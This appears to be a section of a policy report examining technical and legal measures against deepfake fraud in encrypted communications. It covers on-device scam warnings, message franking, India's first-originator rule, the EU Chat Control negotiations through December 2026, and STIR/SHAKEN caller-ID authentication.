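Companies have already shipped several checks on the receiver's side. Google's Scam Detection listens to phone calls on Pixel phones and warns the user when the caller follows a typical fraud pattern, such as asking for gift cards to release a delivery. Google's help page *Use Scam Detection* lists the United States and 12 other countries. On recent models the analysis uses Gemini Nano, a language model that runs on the phone, and the phone neither stores the audio nor sends it anywhere. The feature is off by default and never runs on calls with the user's contacts. It beeps at the start of the call and every few minutes, which is fair to an honest caller but also alerts a fraudster. In February 2026, Google's *Staying One Step Ahead* announced an extension to Samsung's Galaxy S26 phones in the United States, though the help page still mentions only Pixels.

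The version for text messages is on by default for conversations with people outside the user's contacts. Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android* attributes the difference from the call version to call audio being more temporary than messages, which the phone stores anyway. If the user reports a conversation, Google and the phone companies receive the sender's details and recent messages. Otherwise, the messages stay on the phone.

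WhatsApp followed in August 2026 with a test version of Scam Alert, which checks messages on the phone. Meta (2026) says that no message content leaves the device for this purpose. The phones send only counts of warnings and of what users did next. Meta receives these counts as totals with random noise added, so they reveal almost nothing about any one person. Users can check the feature's activity in an in-app log. If someone marks a chat as trusted after a warning, they can choose to send WhatsApp the last five messages they received in that chat to help correct false alarms.

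Apple's on-device checks look for nudity, gore and violence. One of them, Communication Safety, covers children's accounts in Messages, FaceTime and other apps, and Apple offers adults a similar warning. Apple does not learn when a phone finds something. The software should detect nudity whether a picture came from a camera or an AI tool, so it could catch many of the fake nudes that schoolboys share. But the warning goes to the boy who opened the picture, not the girl it shows, and he may well want to see it. A child under 13 needs a parent's permission to view it if the parent has set a passcode.

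Companies have published few results. Google says Android protects users from more than 10 billion suspected malicious calls and messages a month, but that total counts everything that any of Android's defences blocked or flagged as possible spam. Google also says the alerts have made people more cautious, citing its own research and a survey of beta users, but it gave no figures. On its help page, it says only that Scam Detection "is not 100% accurate". The South Korean carriers have published more, but not their false positive rates. Their services also look for synthetic voices, while Google's and WhatsApp's look only for scams.

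### Sealed servers

Typical phones cannot run the largest models, or Fraunhofer's detector for video meetings. Meta has built a possible way round this for WhatsApp's AI features, such as message summaries, which run on its servers inside a trusted execution environment. This part of the hardware isolates a program and its data from everyone else, including the people who operate the machine. According to Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), the hardware signs a fingerprint of the program it has loaded, and the phone verifies that signature before sending anything. A user who doubted a voice message could, in principle, send the clip to a large detector running in this environment and get back an answer that Meta could not read. The signed fingerprint would also let a regulator confirm exactly which detector was running, which is better evidence than a company can offer about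 detectors running on millions of phones.

The guarantee is weaker than encryption's, or at least rests on different things. Knodel and colleagues point out that users have to trust the hardware's makers, and that researchers have repeatedly broken such hardware, sometimes in ways nobody knows how to fix fully. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that a pre-launch audit of WhatsApp's system found several flaws that compromised its privacy, all of which Meta patched. Fully homomorphic encryption, a purely mathematical alternative, lets a server compute on data without decrypting it, but Knodel and colleagues cite one company's estimate that running an average-sized language model this way costs about $5,000 per word.

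Meta (2025) says these features must be optional and people must be able to exclude their most sensitive chats from them. That is sensible for summaries, but if any participant could turn off a safety check for the whole chat, a fraudster would do so. Live calls would be even harder to check, because the receiver's phone would have to upload the sound or picture for as long as the check ran.

### What the company's records reveal

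With end-to-end encryption, the company can still see metadata, such as who contacts whom and when. WhatsApp's relays also need the size of a group call and the network addresses of the phones in it. From its records, a company can spot one device that registers dozens of accounts, or a phone number that many people block on the same day. These checks don't depend on whether a voice is synthetic, so better voice cloning does not weaken them.

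Account details may help against a fraudster who approaches only one person and so leaves few such traces. WhatsApp's privacy policy lists profile names and pictures among the data the company collects, so WhatsApp could compare a new account with the names and faces of people criminals often impersonate. Signal can't do this because it encrypts profiles. A service could also tell the receiver that the sender's account is two days old or that its number comes from another country, which might have made the Fideuram chairman hesitate when he received a message under his chief executive's name.

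These checks also have drawbacks. Any suspension system will suspend some innocent people, who need a way to complain. In April 2026, the Delhi High Court heard a challenge from three lawyers to bans on their WhatsApp accounts. LiveLaw reports that WhatsApp had already lifted the bans, and that the judge referred the lawyers to a government-appointed appeals committee. Contact records are also revealing. When Delhi police sought WhatsApp data linked to a man accused of fake bomb threats, a magistrate refused because disclosure might violate other people's privacy. On appeal, Bar and Bench reports, a High Court judge asked whether the people whose numbers a suspect had saved would even know about it. A duty to detect fraud from metadata would give a company like Signal, which keeps almost none, a reason to start collecting it.

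### How a receiver can prove what arrived

The receiver of an encrypted message can read it and show it to the company, but the company cannot otherwise tell whether the receiver has altered it. Message franking, which Facebook introduced for encrypted Messenger chats in 2016, lets the company check this without being able to read messages before they are reported.

The sender's app picks a random key *k* and computes a tag *t* = HMAC(*k*, *m*), where *m* is the message. HMAC is a keyed hash, which produces a short string that nobody can compute without the key. The app puts *m* and *k* inside the encrypted message and attaches *t* to the outside. The company cannot read *m*, and *t* looks random to it. It adds a stamp *s* = HMAC(*K*, *t*, sender, receiver, time), using a key *K* that it keeps secret, and delivers everything. The receiver's app decrypts the message, recomputes *t* and rejects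 the message if the two tags do not match.

To report the message, the receiver sends the company *m*, *k*, *t* and *s*. The company recomputes both values. If they match, that account sent exactly that message at that time, because finding another message and key with the same tag is infeasible. Only the company has *K*, so a newspaper, for example, cannot use this check to verify a leaked chat. It is easy to make mistakes when designing such a system. In 2018 the cryptographers Yevgeniy Dodis, Paul Grubbs, Thomas Ristenpart and Joanne Woodage showed that a sender could craft one encrypted Messenger attachment that opened as two different pictures, so that the abusive one did not appear in the victim's report.

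A confirmed report shows which account sent a clip, but not whether AI made it. Once the company has the clip, it can run any detector on it. Fakes should be much more common among reported clips than among all clips, which makes false alarms less of a problem. But somebody in the chat has to report the clip first. If a girl's classmates share a fake nude of her in a group she isn't in, one of them has to report it or show it to her so she can.

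Franking suits stored messages better than calls. Zoom says participants in an encrypted meeting can authorise it to receive content in support of an abuse report, but Google Meet disables abuse reporting in encrypted calls. A recording is also weaker proof than a franked message, because everyone in a group call holds the key that decrypts a given speaker's video and could use it to encrypt a forged frame.

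### India's first-sender rule

India's 2021 rules go beyond reports and require a messaging service with more than five million registered users in the country to be able to identify the "first originator" of a message when a court or authorised official orders it. The rule covers serious offences against the state or public order, rape, and offences involving sexually explicit or child sexual abuse material, if the crime carries at least five years in prison. Officials may not use it if a less intrusive method would work, and the service does not have to hand over the contents of messages. The rule usually wouldn't cover an ordinary deepfake fraud, but it might cover a fake nude.

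The government suggested that each phone compute a hash of every message before encrypting it, and that the company keep the hash with the sender's account and the time. Identical messages have identical hashes, however the app encrypts them. If an order named a particular message, the company would compute its hash and look up the first account to have sent it. Storage is not the obstacle. WhatsApp said in 2020 that its users sent about 100 billion messages a day, so storing a 32-byte hash for each would take 3.2 terabytes a day.

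A hash is computed from the message's content, so anyone who holds the list of hashes can test a guess by hashing it and searching for a match. If a message contains only a six-digit code, a laptop can hash all million possibilities in about a second. A company with the list could find everyone who had forwarded a given leaflet. Adding a different random value to each message before hashing would prevent this, but identical messages would then have different hashes, so the tracing would fail. The security researcher Anand Venkatanarayanan, in a question-and-answer piece by MediaNama (2021), also pointed to forward secrecy, the practice of constantly changing keys so that a stolen key exposes little. Tracing needs a link between messages that outlasts those keys.

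The hash is also poor evidence of who sent something first. Changing one letter of a text or recompressing a picture produces a new hash, so whoever sends the altered copy appears to be the first sender. If a message came from abroad, the rule counts the first person in India to send it as the originator, so the police could end up looking for a student who copied a fake video from a foreign website.

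In 2019 Nirvan Tyagi, Ian Miers and Thomas Ristenpart proposed a narrower design, in which each forwarded message carries a key that opens an encrypted record of where it came from. The company can follow the chain back only after a receiver reports the message and hands over the key. Messages that nobody reports stay private, which avoids the worst feature of the hash list. But a single report from a large group would be enough to expose whoever started a chain, and anyone who copies and pastes a message instead of forwarding it starts a new chain.

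WhatsApp and its parent company challenged the rule in the Delhi High Court. At a hearing in April 2024, WhatsApp's lawyer said that "if we are told to break encryption, then WhatsApp goes", according to Maktoob Media's *We will leave India if told to break encryption*. When the judges asked whether any other country had such a rule, he said there was no such rule anywhere else, "not even in Brazil", according to Udayavani's *Delhi HC adjourns hearing on Facebook, WhatsApp pleas challenging IT rules* (2024). The judges scheduled another hearing for that August.

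### Is a private warning compatible with encryption?

The hash list fails Knodel and colleagues' test because the company learns something about every message. A warning that appears only on the receiver's screen seems to pass, because the receiver was always entitled to read the message and software on the same phone adds no new reader. Knodel and colleagues call processing on the user's own device fully compatible with end-to-end encryption, as long as nothing leaves the device.

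Critics worry more about what this detection could lead to. When Google announced its scam detection for calls in May 2024, Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, called it dangerous because it prepared the way for client-side scanning. In her view, it would be a short step from detecting scams to detecting people seeking an abortion or blowing the whistle on an employer. The American digital rights group EFF wants EU law to state explicitly that client-side scanning is incompatible with encryption. It also argues that a "voluntary" measure stops being voluntary once regulators count it towards a legal obligation to reduce risk, and that could happen to warnings too.

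Apple, Google and Meta can already change their software with any update, so a scam detector gives them no new power to abuse users' trust in secret. Meta has also tried to make secret abuse harder. InfoQ (2026) reports that phones download Scam Alert's model anonymously, so Meta's servers cannot send a special version to one person. CyberInsider adds that Meta plans to publish the model so that outsiders can check whether it looks only for scams. These safeguards do little against a government that acts openly. A legislature can more easily order a company to report the results of a check that already runs on a billion phones than order it to build one. Whittaker's objection is therefore a reasonable political prediction more than a claim that the present feature breaks encryption.

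Meta's statistics are harder to judge. Knodel and colleagues say that software processing encrypted content should use that content only to carry out the user's request, and they give collecting aggregate statistics as an example of another use. Read strictly, this rule excludes Scam Alert's noisy totals, although they reveal far less about any one person than the volume levels that WhatsApp's relays already receive.

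Consent is harder to settle. Knodel and colleagues recommend that AI features in encrypted apps generally stay off until the user chooses them. Google follows that advice for calls, but for texts from strangers it turns the warning on by default and lets people switch it off. The second approach seems a fair compromise, provided the result stays on the phone. A pensioner who most needs a warning is probably among the least likely to look for the setting, so a strict opt-in rule would leave many of the likeliest victims without help.

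A law that made the warning compulsory would change the default and also prevent owners from removing the software. A regulator would then want evidence that the software worked. If phones had to send more data to provide that evidence, the warning software would gradually become a reporting system. The regulator could instead test the published model on its own collection of genuine and fraudulent calls, which would measure how often the model was wrong without taking data from anyone's phone.

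## What did the dispute over client-side scanning settle?

Governments have tried to require client-side scanning, in which phones scan content and report what they find to someone other than the user. Almost every serious proposal for it has targeted images of child sexual abuse. The public argument intensified with Apple's 2021 plan and was still under way in Brussels in December 2026. This dispute is the closest precedent for a duty to look for deepfakes in private chats.

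### How companies search for abuse images

Companies that can read the content they carry have long searched it for known images of child abuse. A child-protection body confirms that a picture shows abuse, computes a hash of it and adds the hash to a list. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American one, keep such lists.

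An ordinary hash would be of little use here, because it changes completely when someone resizes a picture. A perceptual hash summarises what the picture looks like, so similar pictures get similar hashes. One simple kind shrinks the picture to a grid of grey squares, nine across and eight down, and records whether each square is brighter than its right-hand neighbour. Recompressing the picture might flip two or three of the resulting 64 bits, so the software could count two pictures as a match if their hashes differ in five bits or fewer.

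If every bit were random, the hashes of two unrelated pictures would differ in about 32 bits, and about one pair in 2.2 trillion would differ in five or fewer. With a list of a million hashes, about one innocent picture in 2.2 million would match something by accident. Real pictures are less random (many have a bright sky above dark ground), so a real system of this kind would produce more false matches, and companies use longer hashes, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA. American law requires companies to report abuse material they know of to NCMEC, but not to search for it. NCMEC received 36.2 million reports in 2023, and it passes reports on to the police.

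Finding abuse material that nobody has reviewed before requires a classifier, which estimates from the picture alone whether it shows abuse. The software has to judge the person's age and the reason for the nudity. In 2022 Kashmir Hill reported in the New York Times that a father in San Francisco had photographed his toddler's groin infection for a doctor. Google flagged the pictures and closed his account. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google did not restore the account.

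The EU's interim law treats the two methods differently. A company may report a match with a known image straight away, but a person must confirm new material, or a suspected attempt to groom a child, before the company reports it. The law's text appears in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a 15 July document that includes Parliament's final amendments.

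### Apple's plan

In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check users' photos for known child abuse images before uploading them to iCloud. The phone would compute a perceptual hash of each photo and compare it with a list built from hashes supplied by at least two child-protection organisations in different countries. Cryptography would hide both the list and the results from the phone's owner. Apple could open the results only after about 30 photos from one account had matched. Staff would then look at small copies of those photos, close the account and report it to NCMEC.

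The threshold of 30 matches was the main protection against false alarms. Apple assumed that its hash would wrongly match one photo in a million. At that rate, someone with a million photos should expect one false match, and the chance of 30 would be far below one in a trillion if the errors were independent.

Within two weeks a developer had extracted a version of the hash function from Apple's existing software, and other researchers soon made an image of grey noise with the same hash as a photograph of a dog. Apple said that its final version would be different and that a second hash on its servers would catch such false matches. More than 90 civil society groups asked Apple to drop the plan. Apple paused it in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022, on the day it announced optional end-to-end encryption for iCloud photos. In 2023 Apple told a child-safety group that scanning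 for one kind of content would open the way to bulk surveillance. It kept the on-device nudity warnings for children, which report nothing to Apple.

### "Bugs in our Pockets" and its critics

The fullest case against such plans is *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), by Hal Abelson, Ross Anderson and twelve other computer scientists, including Whitfield Diffie. They argued that scanning on the device is a bulk search of people who are not suspected of anything. A company that scans its own servers sees only what users have given it, but software on a phone can reach everything on the phone, and only a policy decision limits it to uploads or messages.

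Their second concern was that the software could be repurposed. It looks for whatever is on its list, and outsiders cannot check the list because it consists of hashes of pictures that are illegal to possess. A government that wanted to find people sharing a protest leaflet would only need to have the leaflet's hash added. The scanner would also give criminals and spies one more program to attack on every phone.

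They also thought client-side scanning would not reliably catch offenders. An offender has a copy of the software and can study it, alter pictures until they no longer match, or send someone innocent-looking pictures that do match to incriminate them.

Child-protection bodies reply that a child suffers again each time someone shares the images, and that encryption prevents a search that used to find them. The IWF has argued for upload prevention, in which the phone compares a picture with the list of known abuse images just before encrypting it and blocks any match. The phone need not report the match, which answers part of the surveillance objection, but the method still relies on a secret list and on software that acts against the phone's owner. Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, argued in 2022 that designers could make client-side scanning safe in many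 situations, partly by having child-protection bodies control the list instead of governments.

NCMEC's figures for 2023 support both sides. WhatsApp cannot read its users' messages, but it made about 1.4 million reports because it checks profile and group pictures and receives complaints from users. Apple made 267. So a company with encrypted chats can do a great deal if it tries. But Facebook made 17.8 million reports that year, almost all of them before Messenger encrypted chats by default. Many of those reports concern copies of the same few images, so the difference between Facebook and WhatsApp in the number of offenders is probably much smaller.

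### The EU's attempt to require scanning

In Europe the dispute centered on an exemption from privacy law. Since December 2020 the EU's ePrivacy Directive, which protects the confidentiality of phone calls, has also covered messaging apps and web email. Companies that had been scanning messages for abuse images lost their legal basis for doing so, and in 2021 the EU passed a temporary exemption that let them continue voluntarily.

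In May 2022 the European Commission proposed permanent rules, which critics called "Chat Control", under which authorities could order a service to search for known and new child sexual abuse images and for grooming. Encrypted services were not exempt, and since their servers cannot read messages, an order would in practice have required client-side scanning. Parliament rejected the general search in 2023 and asked for orders against suspects only. The proposal stalled for much longer in the Council of the EU, where the governments negotiate. Denmark, which chaired the Council in late 2025, tried to revive mandatory detection even for encrypted services but gave up after several governments, including Germany's, objected (Pingen 2025, *CSAM Regulation*).

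On 26 November 2025 the Council settled on a position without mandatory detection, which would make the voluntary exemption permanent. Some governments were still unhappy. In statements the Council recorded, the Netherlands welcomed the removal of mandatory detection, while Italy opposed mass scanning for unknown images or for grooming in chats. The Commission had wanted more, and according to *COREPER Meeting 5 November 2025* (2025), a German diplomatic record, it made a "forceful appeal" at a meeting of ambassadors three weeks earlier and stressed how much the police depend on images that people share online.

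| Institution | Who could be searched in private messages | Would a service have to search? | End-to-end encrypted messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2022 | Everyone on a service | Yes, if ordered | Included |
| Parliament, since 2023 | Specific users or groups under suspicion, with a judge's approval | Yes, if ordered | Excluded |
| Council, since November 2025 | Everyone on a service | No | Excluded, though a leaked proposal of late November 2026 would drop the express protection |

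Meanwhile the temporary exemption was about to lapse, and the Commission proposed extending it to April 2028. Parliament first tried to narrow it. Under that version, according to the European Parliament's *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive*, companies could have searched for new images and grooming only after a concrete report, and only as far as that report required. Talks with the Council failed, Parliament rejected the extension on 26 March 2026 by 311 votes to 228, and the exemption expired on 3 April. ACT, a trade association of app developers, complained in *policymakers can protect children without breaking the internet* (2026) that companies had lost legal clarity. Some companies kept scanning anyway, which Meister (2026), in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*, considers illegal. Meister writes for netzpolitik.org, a German news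 site that has long opposed the plans.

The Council then revived the exemption by adopting its own version of a law that Parliament had voted down, which is unusual. At this second reading, the EU treaties require a majority of all members of Parliament, 361 of 720, to reject the Council's text. In *Chat Control*, Alexandersson (2026), a Swedish campaigner who calls the procedure trickery, reports that 314 members voted to reject the text on 9 July and 276 voted the other way. The text therefore survived although most of those voting opposed it. Amendments also need 361 votes, and one that takes encrypted chats out of the law passed, so protecting encryption won more support than rejecting the whole text.

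The result is Regulation (EU) 2026/1881, which runs until 3 April 2028, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), from the community-written site anoni.net. It does not apply to messages to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". The words "will be" matter most for client-side scanning, which checks messages on the sender's phone before the app encrypts them. Because the regulation is an exemption from a prohibition, the prohibition still protects the encrypted chats it leaves out.

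### The negotiations up to December 2026

The permanent law was still unfinished on 5 December 2026. Parliament, the Council and the Commission have been negotiating it since December 2025 in meetings called trilogues. Before the April 2026 trilogue, the Council of the EU (2026) noted that both sides excluded encrypted messages from detection, and it expected an agreement on encryption. A June note to the ambassadors (*Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026) records a slightly different compromise, in which the law would cover encrypted services but would not oblige them to decrypt anything or create access to encrypted data. These services might still have to assess how abusers use them and reduce the risk.

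The harder dispute concerned chats that companies can read. The sixth trilogue, on 29 September, ended without agreement on scanning them, as Rudl reported in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (2026). Parliament wanted searches only of particular users, with a judge's approval, and only for known images. *Chat Control 2* (Alexandersson, 2026), which summarises the Council's note on the meeting, reports that the governments had not authorised the Council's chair, by then Ireland, to accept this for private messages. Some governments opposed targeted orders, and others opposed any order that would lead to indiscriminate scanning.

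By late November, Ireland was considering approaching the leaders of Parliament's political groups, bypassing Parliament's negotiators, according to a German diplomatic cable that Rudl describes in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (2026). Ireland denied having contacted the group leaders. The encryption compromise also came into doubt. Reuter reports in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (2026) on a leaked Irish proposal to drop the express protection of encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could let companies choose to use client-side scanning. Nearly 600 scientists signed an open letter against the plans, according to Breyer in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (2026). Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the law,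 predicted in his headline that the governments would approve the new mandate.

The ambassadors met on 2 December to discuss it. Reuter's article that afternoon did not report a result, and none seems to have become public by 5 December. Ireland hoped to finish the negotiations at the next trilogue, which was due on 8 December.

### Legal limits on monitoring

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights limits what the negotiators can agree, because it protects the confidentiality of communications and requires any restriction to be necessary and proportionate. The interim law acknowledges that voluntary scanning interferes with the rights of every user of the service, including those whose messages contain nothing illegal. The Council's lawyers consider it unlawful to search private communications without suspicion. Meister reports that in June 2026 they objected to the proposed compromise for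 the same reason, though they saw no problem with voluntary scanning of public content.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online intermediaries, forbids any general obligation on them to monitor what they transmit or store. The EU's Court of Justice has allowed narrower orders. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook* (2019), it ruled that a court could order the removal of posts identical or equivalent to one already found unlawful, provided that the company did not have to assess each one independently. Matching a known abuse image fits that description quite well, unlike deciding whether an unfamiliar voice is synthetic and whether it deceives anyone.

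The most important ruling on encryption comes from the European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU court but guides how the Charter is interpreted. In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), Russia's security service had ordered Telegram to help decrypt the messages of six users suspected of terrorism offences. Telegram said it could not decrypt end-to-end encrypted chats without weakening encryption for everyone. The court found that the Russian law violated the right to private life because a duty to decrypt such messages risked weakening encryption for all users, which was disproportionate to the law's aim.

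The judgment is strong authority against backdoors, but the law it addressed also let the security service access stored messages with few safeguards, and the court did not rule on software that checks messages before encryption. A government could argue that client-side scanning leaves the encryption intact. Britain, which is also bound by the court, has not settled the question. Its Online Safety Act 2023 lets the regulator, Ofcom, require services to use accredited technology to find child abuse material even in private messages, although ministers said Ofcom would not use the power until this was technically feasible.

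The EU's exemption covers only child sexual abuse, so a company that searched private messages for synthetic media on its own servers would need another legal basis. Under the ePrivacy Directive, that could be the consent of "the users concerned", which on a call presumably means both people, or a national law for a purpose such as preventing crime. The exemption also excludes audio, so even to detect child abuse, companies cannot use it to scan voice messages or calls, which carried the cloned voices in the Rubio and Fideuram cases. Neither the interim law nor the draft permanent one covers ordinary phone calls, because both apply only to services that do not depend on phone numbers.

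A warning that stays on the receiver's phone is much easier to defend legally, because only the user learns anything, which makes it hard to call it interception. The directive restricts companies from reading data on a user's device without consent, but it makes an exception for what a service needs to provide something the user has asked for.

### What carries over to deepfakes

Hash matching is of little use for detecting AI-generated media. It finds copies of pictures that a person has already looked at and judged, whereas a fraudster who clones a voice for one phone call produces new audio. Deepfake detection is therefore closer to the search for new abuse images, which the law treats with more suspicion than the search for known ones.

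Fake nudes are a partial exception. Once a girl has reported one, a service can hash it and look for copies. If she is under 18, a realistic fake can count as child sexual abuse material under EU law. The interim regulation then lets Meta search for it in Instagram's private messages. Those messages lost their optional end-to-end encryption in May 2026, except for any older ones that were sent encrypted.

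The objection that scanning would flag lawful speech is much stronger for other deepfakes. A known abuse image is illegal in nearly every country, whoever sends it, so a correct match is good evidence of a crime. But correctly detecting a synthetic voice is little evidence of one, so if phones reported such detections to the police, most of the people reported would have done nothing wrong.

Deepfake detectors also make mistakes far more often than hash matching does. In the best live-video test, the detector rejected 11.1% of genuine sessions, more than 100,000 times the error rate that Apple assumed for a single photo. Apple's threshold would not help, because it worked on the basis that people who collect abuse images tend to have many of them, while a fraudster may need only one call. A service could instead wait until several victims' phones had flagged the same account, but the phones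 would then have to report their findings, which would again be client-side scanning. Lawmakers could at least adopt the interim regulation's requirement that companies publish the error rates of each technology they use.

The surveillance objection is weaker for fraud, because the person holding the phone wants the check to work. Two people who exchange abuse images will both ignore a warning, so a scanner has to report them to someone else. A finance director who hears a cloned voice is the intended victim, so warning him alone achieves most of what a report would. A reader quoted by Tsai (2025), in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*, made the same distinction between Apple's nudity warnings, which protect the child using the phone, and Chat Control, which aims to catch adults. Forging a match to incriminate someone also becomes pointless, since the worst result is an unnecessary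 warning. But classmates who share a fake nude would ignore a warning, as people who exchange abuse images do, and a duty to catch them by scanning would raise every objection that Apple faced.

Evasion is at least as serious a problem for fraud detection. Apple's design hid the result from the phone so that offenders could not learn which pictures matched. An on-device warning has to display its result, so a fraudster can install the same app, play it a cloned voice and adjust the voice until no warning appears. Publishing the model would reassure the public that it looks only for scams, but it would also make evasion easier.

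The remaining danger of repurposing depends on what the software looks for. A government could not easily turn a detector against a political movement if it analyzes only the texture of a voice and not what the speaker means. Meredith Whittaker's objection applies much more strongly to a detector that analyzes a conversation for signs of a scam. The South Korean carrier KT also compares callers with the voices of known criminals. That list is this field's closest equivalent to a hash database, and somebody could add a dissident's voice to it as easily as a leaflet's hash to Apple's. Scam detection is probably the more useful protection, but it is also among the easiest to abuse.

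A legislature can write limits against this, such as a ban on sending the result to anyone but the user. The European Parliament wrote one in July 2026 when it excluded every message to which end-to-end encryption "will be applied". Less than five months later, the Irish proposal would have left that protection out of the permanent law.

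## What does caller-ID authentication show about duties on carriers?

Since 2021, American phone companies have had to authenticate the number that appears on the receiver's screen. Unlike client-side scanning, which would make carriers examine what people send, this duty does not involve the content of calls. It is the largest experiment so far in making carriers verify the sender, and it has run long enough to produce results.

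### Why caller ID could be faked

Phone companies designed caller ID when few organisations could connect equipment directly to the network and the companies trusted one another. The equipment that started a call supplied the number to display, and each company along the route passed it on. Nobody checked it, partly because honest callers may want to show a different number from the one they are calling from. A hospital with 500 extensions wants every call to show its main number, and a doctor calling from home may want to show the surgery's.

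Internet calling gave the same option to anyone with a computer. The request that sets up an internet call has a field for the caller's number, and the caller's software fills it in. A fraudster could enter the number of the victim's bank, and if the victim had saved that number, the phone would display the bank's name. Faking a number this way is called spoofing.

### How a phone company signs a call

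The TRACED Act of 2019 told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator, to make phone companies adopt a system called STIR/SHAKEN on their internet-based networks by the end of June 2021, with extensions for some. It resembles the signed record that can travel with a photograph, except that a phone company does the signing. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a notice of proposed rules from May 2026, describes the process:

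1. The company that puts the call onto the network builds a short token. It contains the calling number, the number called, the time and an attestation of A, B or C, which states how much the company knows about the caller.
2. The company signs the token with its private key. It puts the token in the request that sets up the call, along with a link to the certificate that holds the matching public key.
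3. Any companies in between pass the token along.
4. The receiver's company follows the link, checks that an approved authority issued the certificate, and verifies the signature. It also compares the token with the call, so a fraudster who copied a token from someone else's call would fail, because the number called or the time would be wrong.

The recipient's carrier can then show the result on the phone or use it in software that decides which calls to block or mark as spam.

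| Attestation | What the signing company vouches for | Share of calls that arrived with it, August 2026 | Share of those calls that were robocalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | It knows the customer and has verified the customer's right to use the number | 33.8% | 1.6% |
| B | It knows the customer but has not verified the right to the number | 5.7% | 3.8% |
| C | It only passed the call on, for example from abroad, or cannot meet the tests for A or B | 8.0% | 7.8% |

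When a carrier gives a call an A, it is in effect claiming that the caller has not spoofed the number. A B or a C does not show whether the number is spoofed, and many honest callers receive one. A firm that rents its numbers from one supplier and makes its calls through another would normally get a B.

An industry body, the Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority (STI-GA), decides which companies may sign calls. A company needs a listing in an FCC database, a revenue form on file and an industry code number. STI-GA's administrator then issues the company a credential, which it exchanges for certificates at one of 11 approved authorities.

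The token contains nothing about the sound of the call. Someone who clones a lawyer's voice but calls from a mobile number registered in their own name qualifies for an A, as does a grandmother calling her family. Many American phones show a tick beside A-level calls, which a receiver could easily take to mean that the voice is genuine too. The FCC's *Advanced Methods To Target and Eliminate Robocalls* (2025) proposed that companies also send the receiver's phone a verified name for the caller. This would be much more useful against impersonation than the tick, provided that somebody had checked the name properly.

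### Signed calls and robocalls

Figures on how many calls arrive signed come from companies that sell related products. Transaction Network Services (TNS) analyses calls for phone companies and sells small carriers a way to replace their old networks. According to GSMA's *TNS 2026 Robocall Report* (2026), TNS found that 85% of traffic between the seven largest American carriers was signed in 2025, compared with 17.5% between smaller ones. A wide gap helps TNS sell its replacement service. But its figure for the large carriers was slightly lower than the 86% that TNS (2025) reported the year before, and the share at A level fell from 95% to 93%.

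TransNexus, which sells call-signing software, measures the share of calls that are signed when they reach its customers. *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) puts the share at 54.8%, the highest TransNexus has recorded, but the three levels in the table add up to only 47.5%, and TransNexus does not explain the difference. The company told the FCC that the share fell from 49% in October 2024 to 38% in September 2025, and *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025* puts it at 44.4%. Some of the later rise may come from a change in the sample, because the data came from "well over a hundred" phone companies in late 2025 and from "hundreds" by the summer of 2026.

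The attestation level gives some indication of whether a call is a robocall, an automated call that plays a recorded or artificial voice. In August 2026 a C-level call was almost five times as likely to be a robocall as an A-level call. But A-level calls are so much more common that they still account for a large share of robocalls. Out of 100,000 calls arriving at TransNexus's customers, about 541 would be A-level robocalls, 217 B-level and 624 C-level. Blocking every C-level call would stop those 624 robocalls, some of which would be lawful, such as reminders from a clinic, along with about 7,400 other calls.

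The companies with the highest share of robocalls among the calls they sign also give most of their calls an A. In July 2026, the ten with the highest shares gave an A to 98.6% of their calls, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from July 2026* (2026). In August, the top ten gave an A to 71%. Some of these companies may be small, so the top ten could change a good deal from month to month.

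It is much harder to tell whether the duty has reduced unwanted calls. YouMail, which sells a call-blocking app, estimated that Americans received about 58.5 billion robocalls in 2019 and 52.8 billion in 2024, a fall of about 10%. Briefly's *Another Monthly Drop in Robocalls* (2025) reports just under 3.8 billion for October 2025, nearly 24% fewer than in October 2024, but the total for the first ten months of the year was nearly 2% higher. The FCC received 906,622 complaints related to robocalls between 2020 and 2024, which In Compliance's *FCC Releases Annual Robocall Report* calls a significant decrease. But people may have stopped complaining because they no longer answer calls from numbers they don't know.

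Fraud losses, by contrast, have risen. According to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, Americans reported losing $692 million to fraud that began with a phone call in 2021, the year the duty took effect, and $948 million in 2024. Reported losses depend on how many victims come forward, and nobody knows what they would have been without signatures. Still, if the duty had made phone fraud much harder, some sign of that should have appeared by now.

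### Older networks

STIR/SHAKEN works only on networks that use internet technology. Older phone networks cannot carry its signed token, so a call that crosses one old link arrives unsigned even if the companies at both ends have modern equipment. The chance of losing the token grows with each handover between companies. If nine out of ten handovers preserved the token, a call that changed hands three times would still have it 73% of the time. If seven out of ten did, the figure would be 34%.

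Small carriers have been slow to replace old equipment because doing so is expensive, and TNS acknowledges that they have had limited money and staff. Some companies may also prefer the old links. TransNexus told the FCC that routing calls over them lets a company claim to follow the rules while avoiding accountability for its calls. ACA International, which represents debt collectors, and other groups alleged that scammers' calls are deliberately routed this way to remove their signatures.

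### Foreign calls

When a call enters the United States from abroad, the first American company to handle it usually knows nothing about the caller and signs it with a C. Canada uses the same system, and STI-GA has been preparing automatic checks so that Canadian companies can verify American signatures. It plans to vet other countries' authorities before accepting their signatures. STI-GA (2026) decided that foreign phone companies may sign calls in the American system, but only calls from American numbers. The FCC has asked whether STI-GA does enough to keep foreign companies out.

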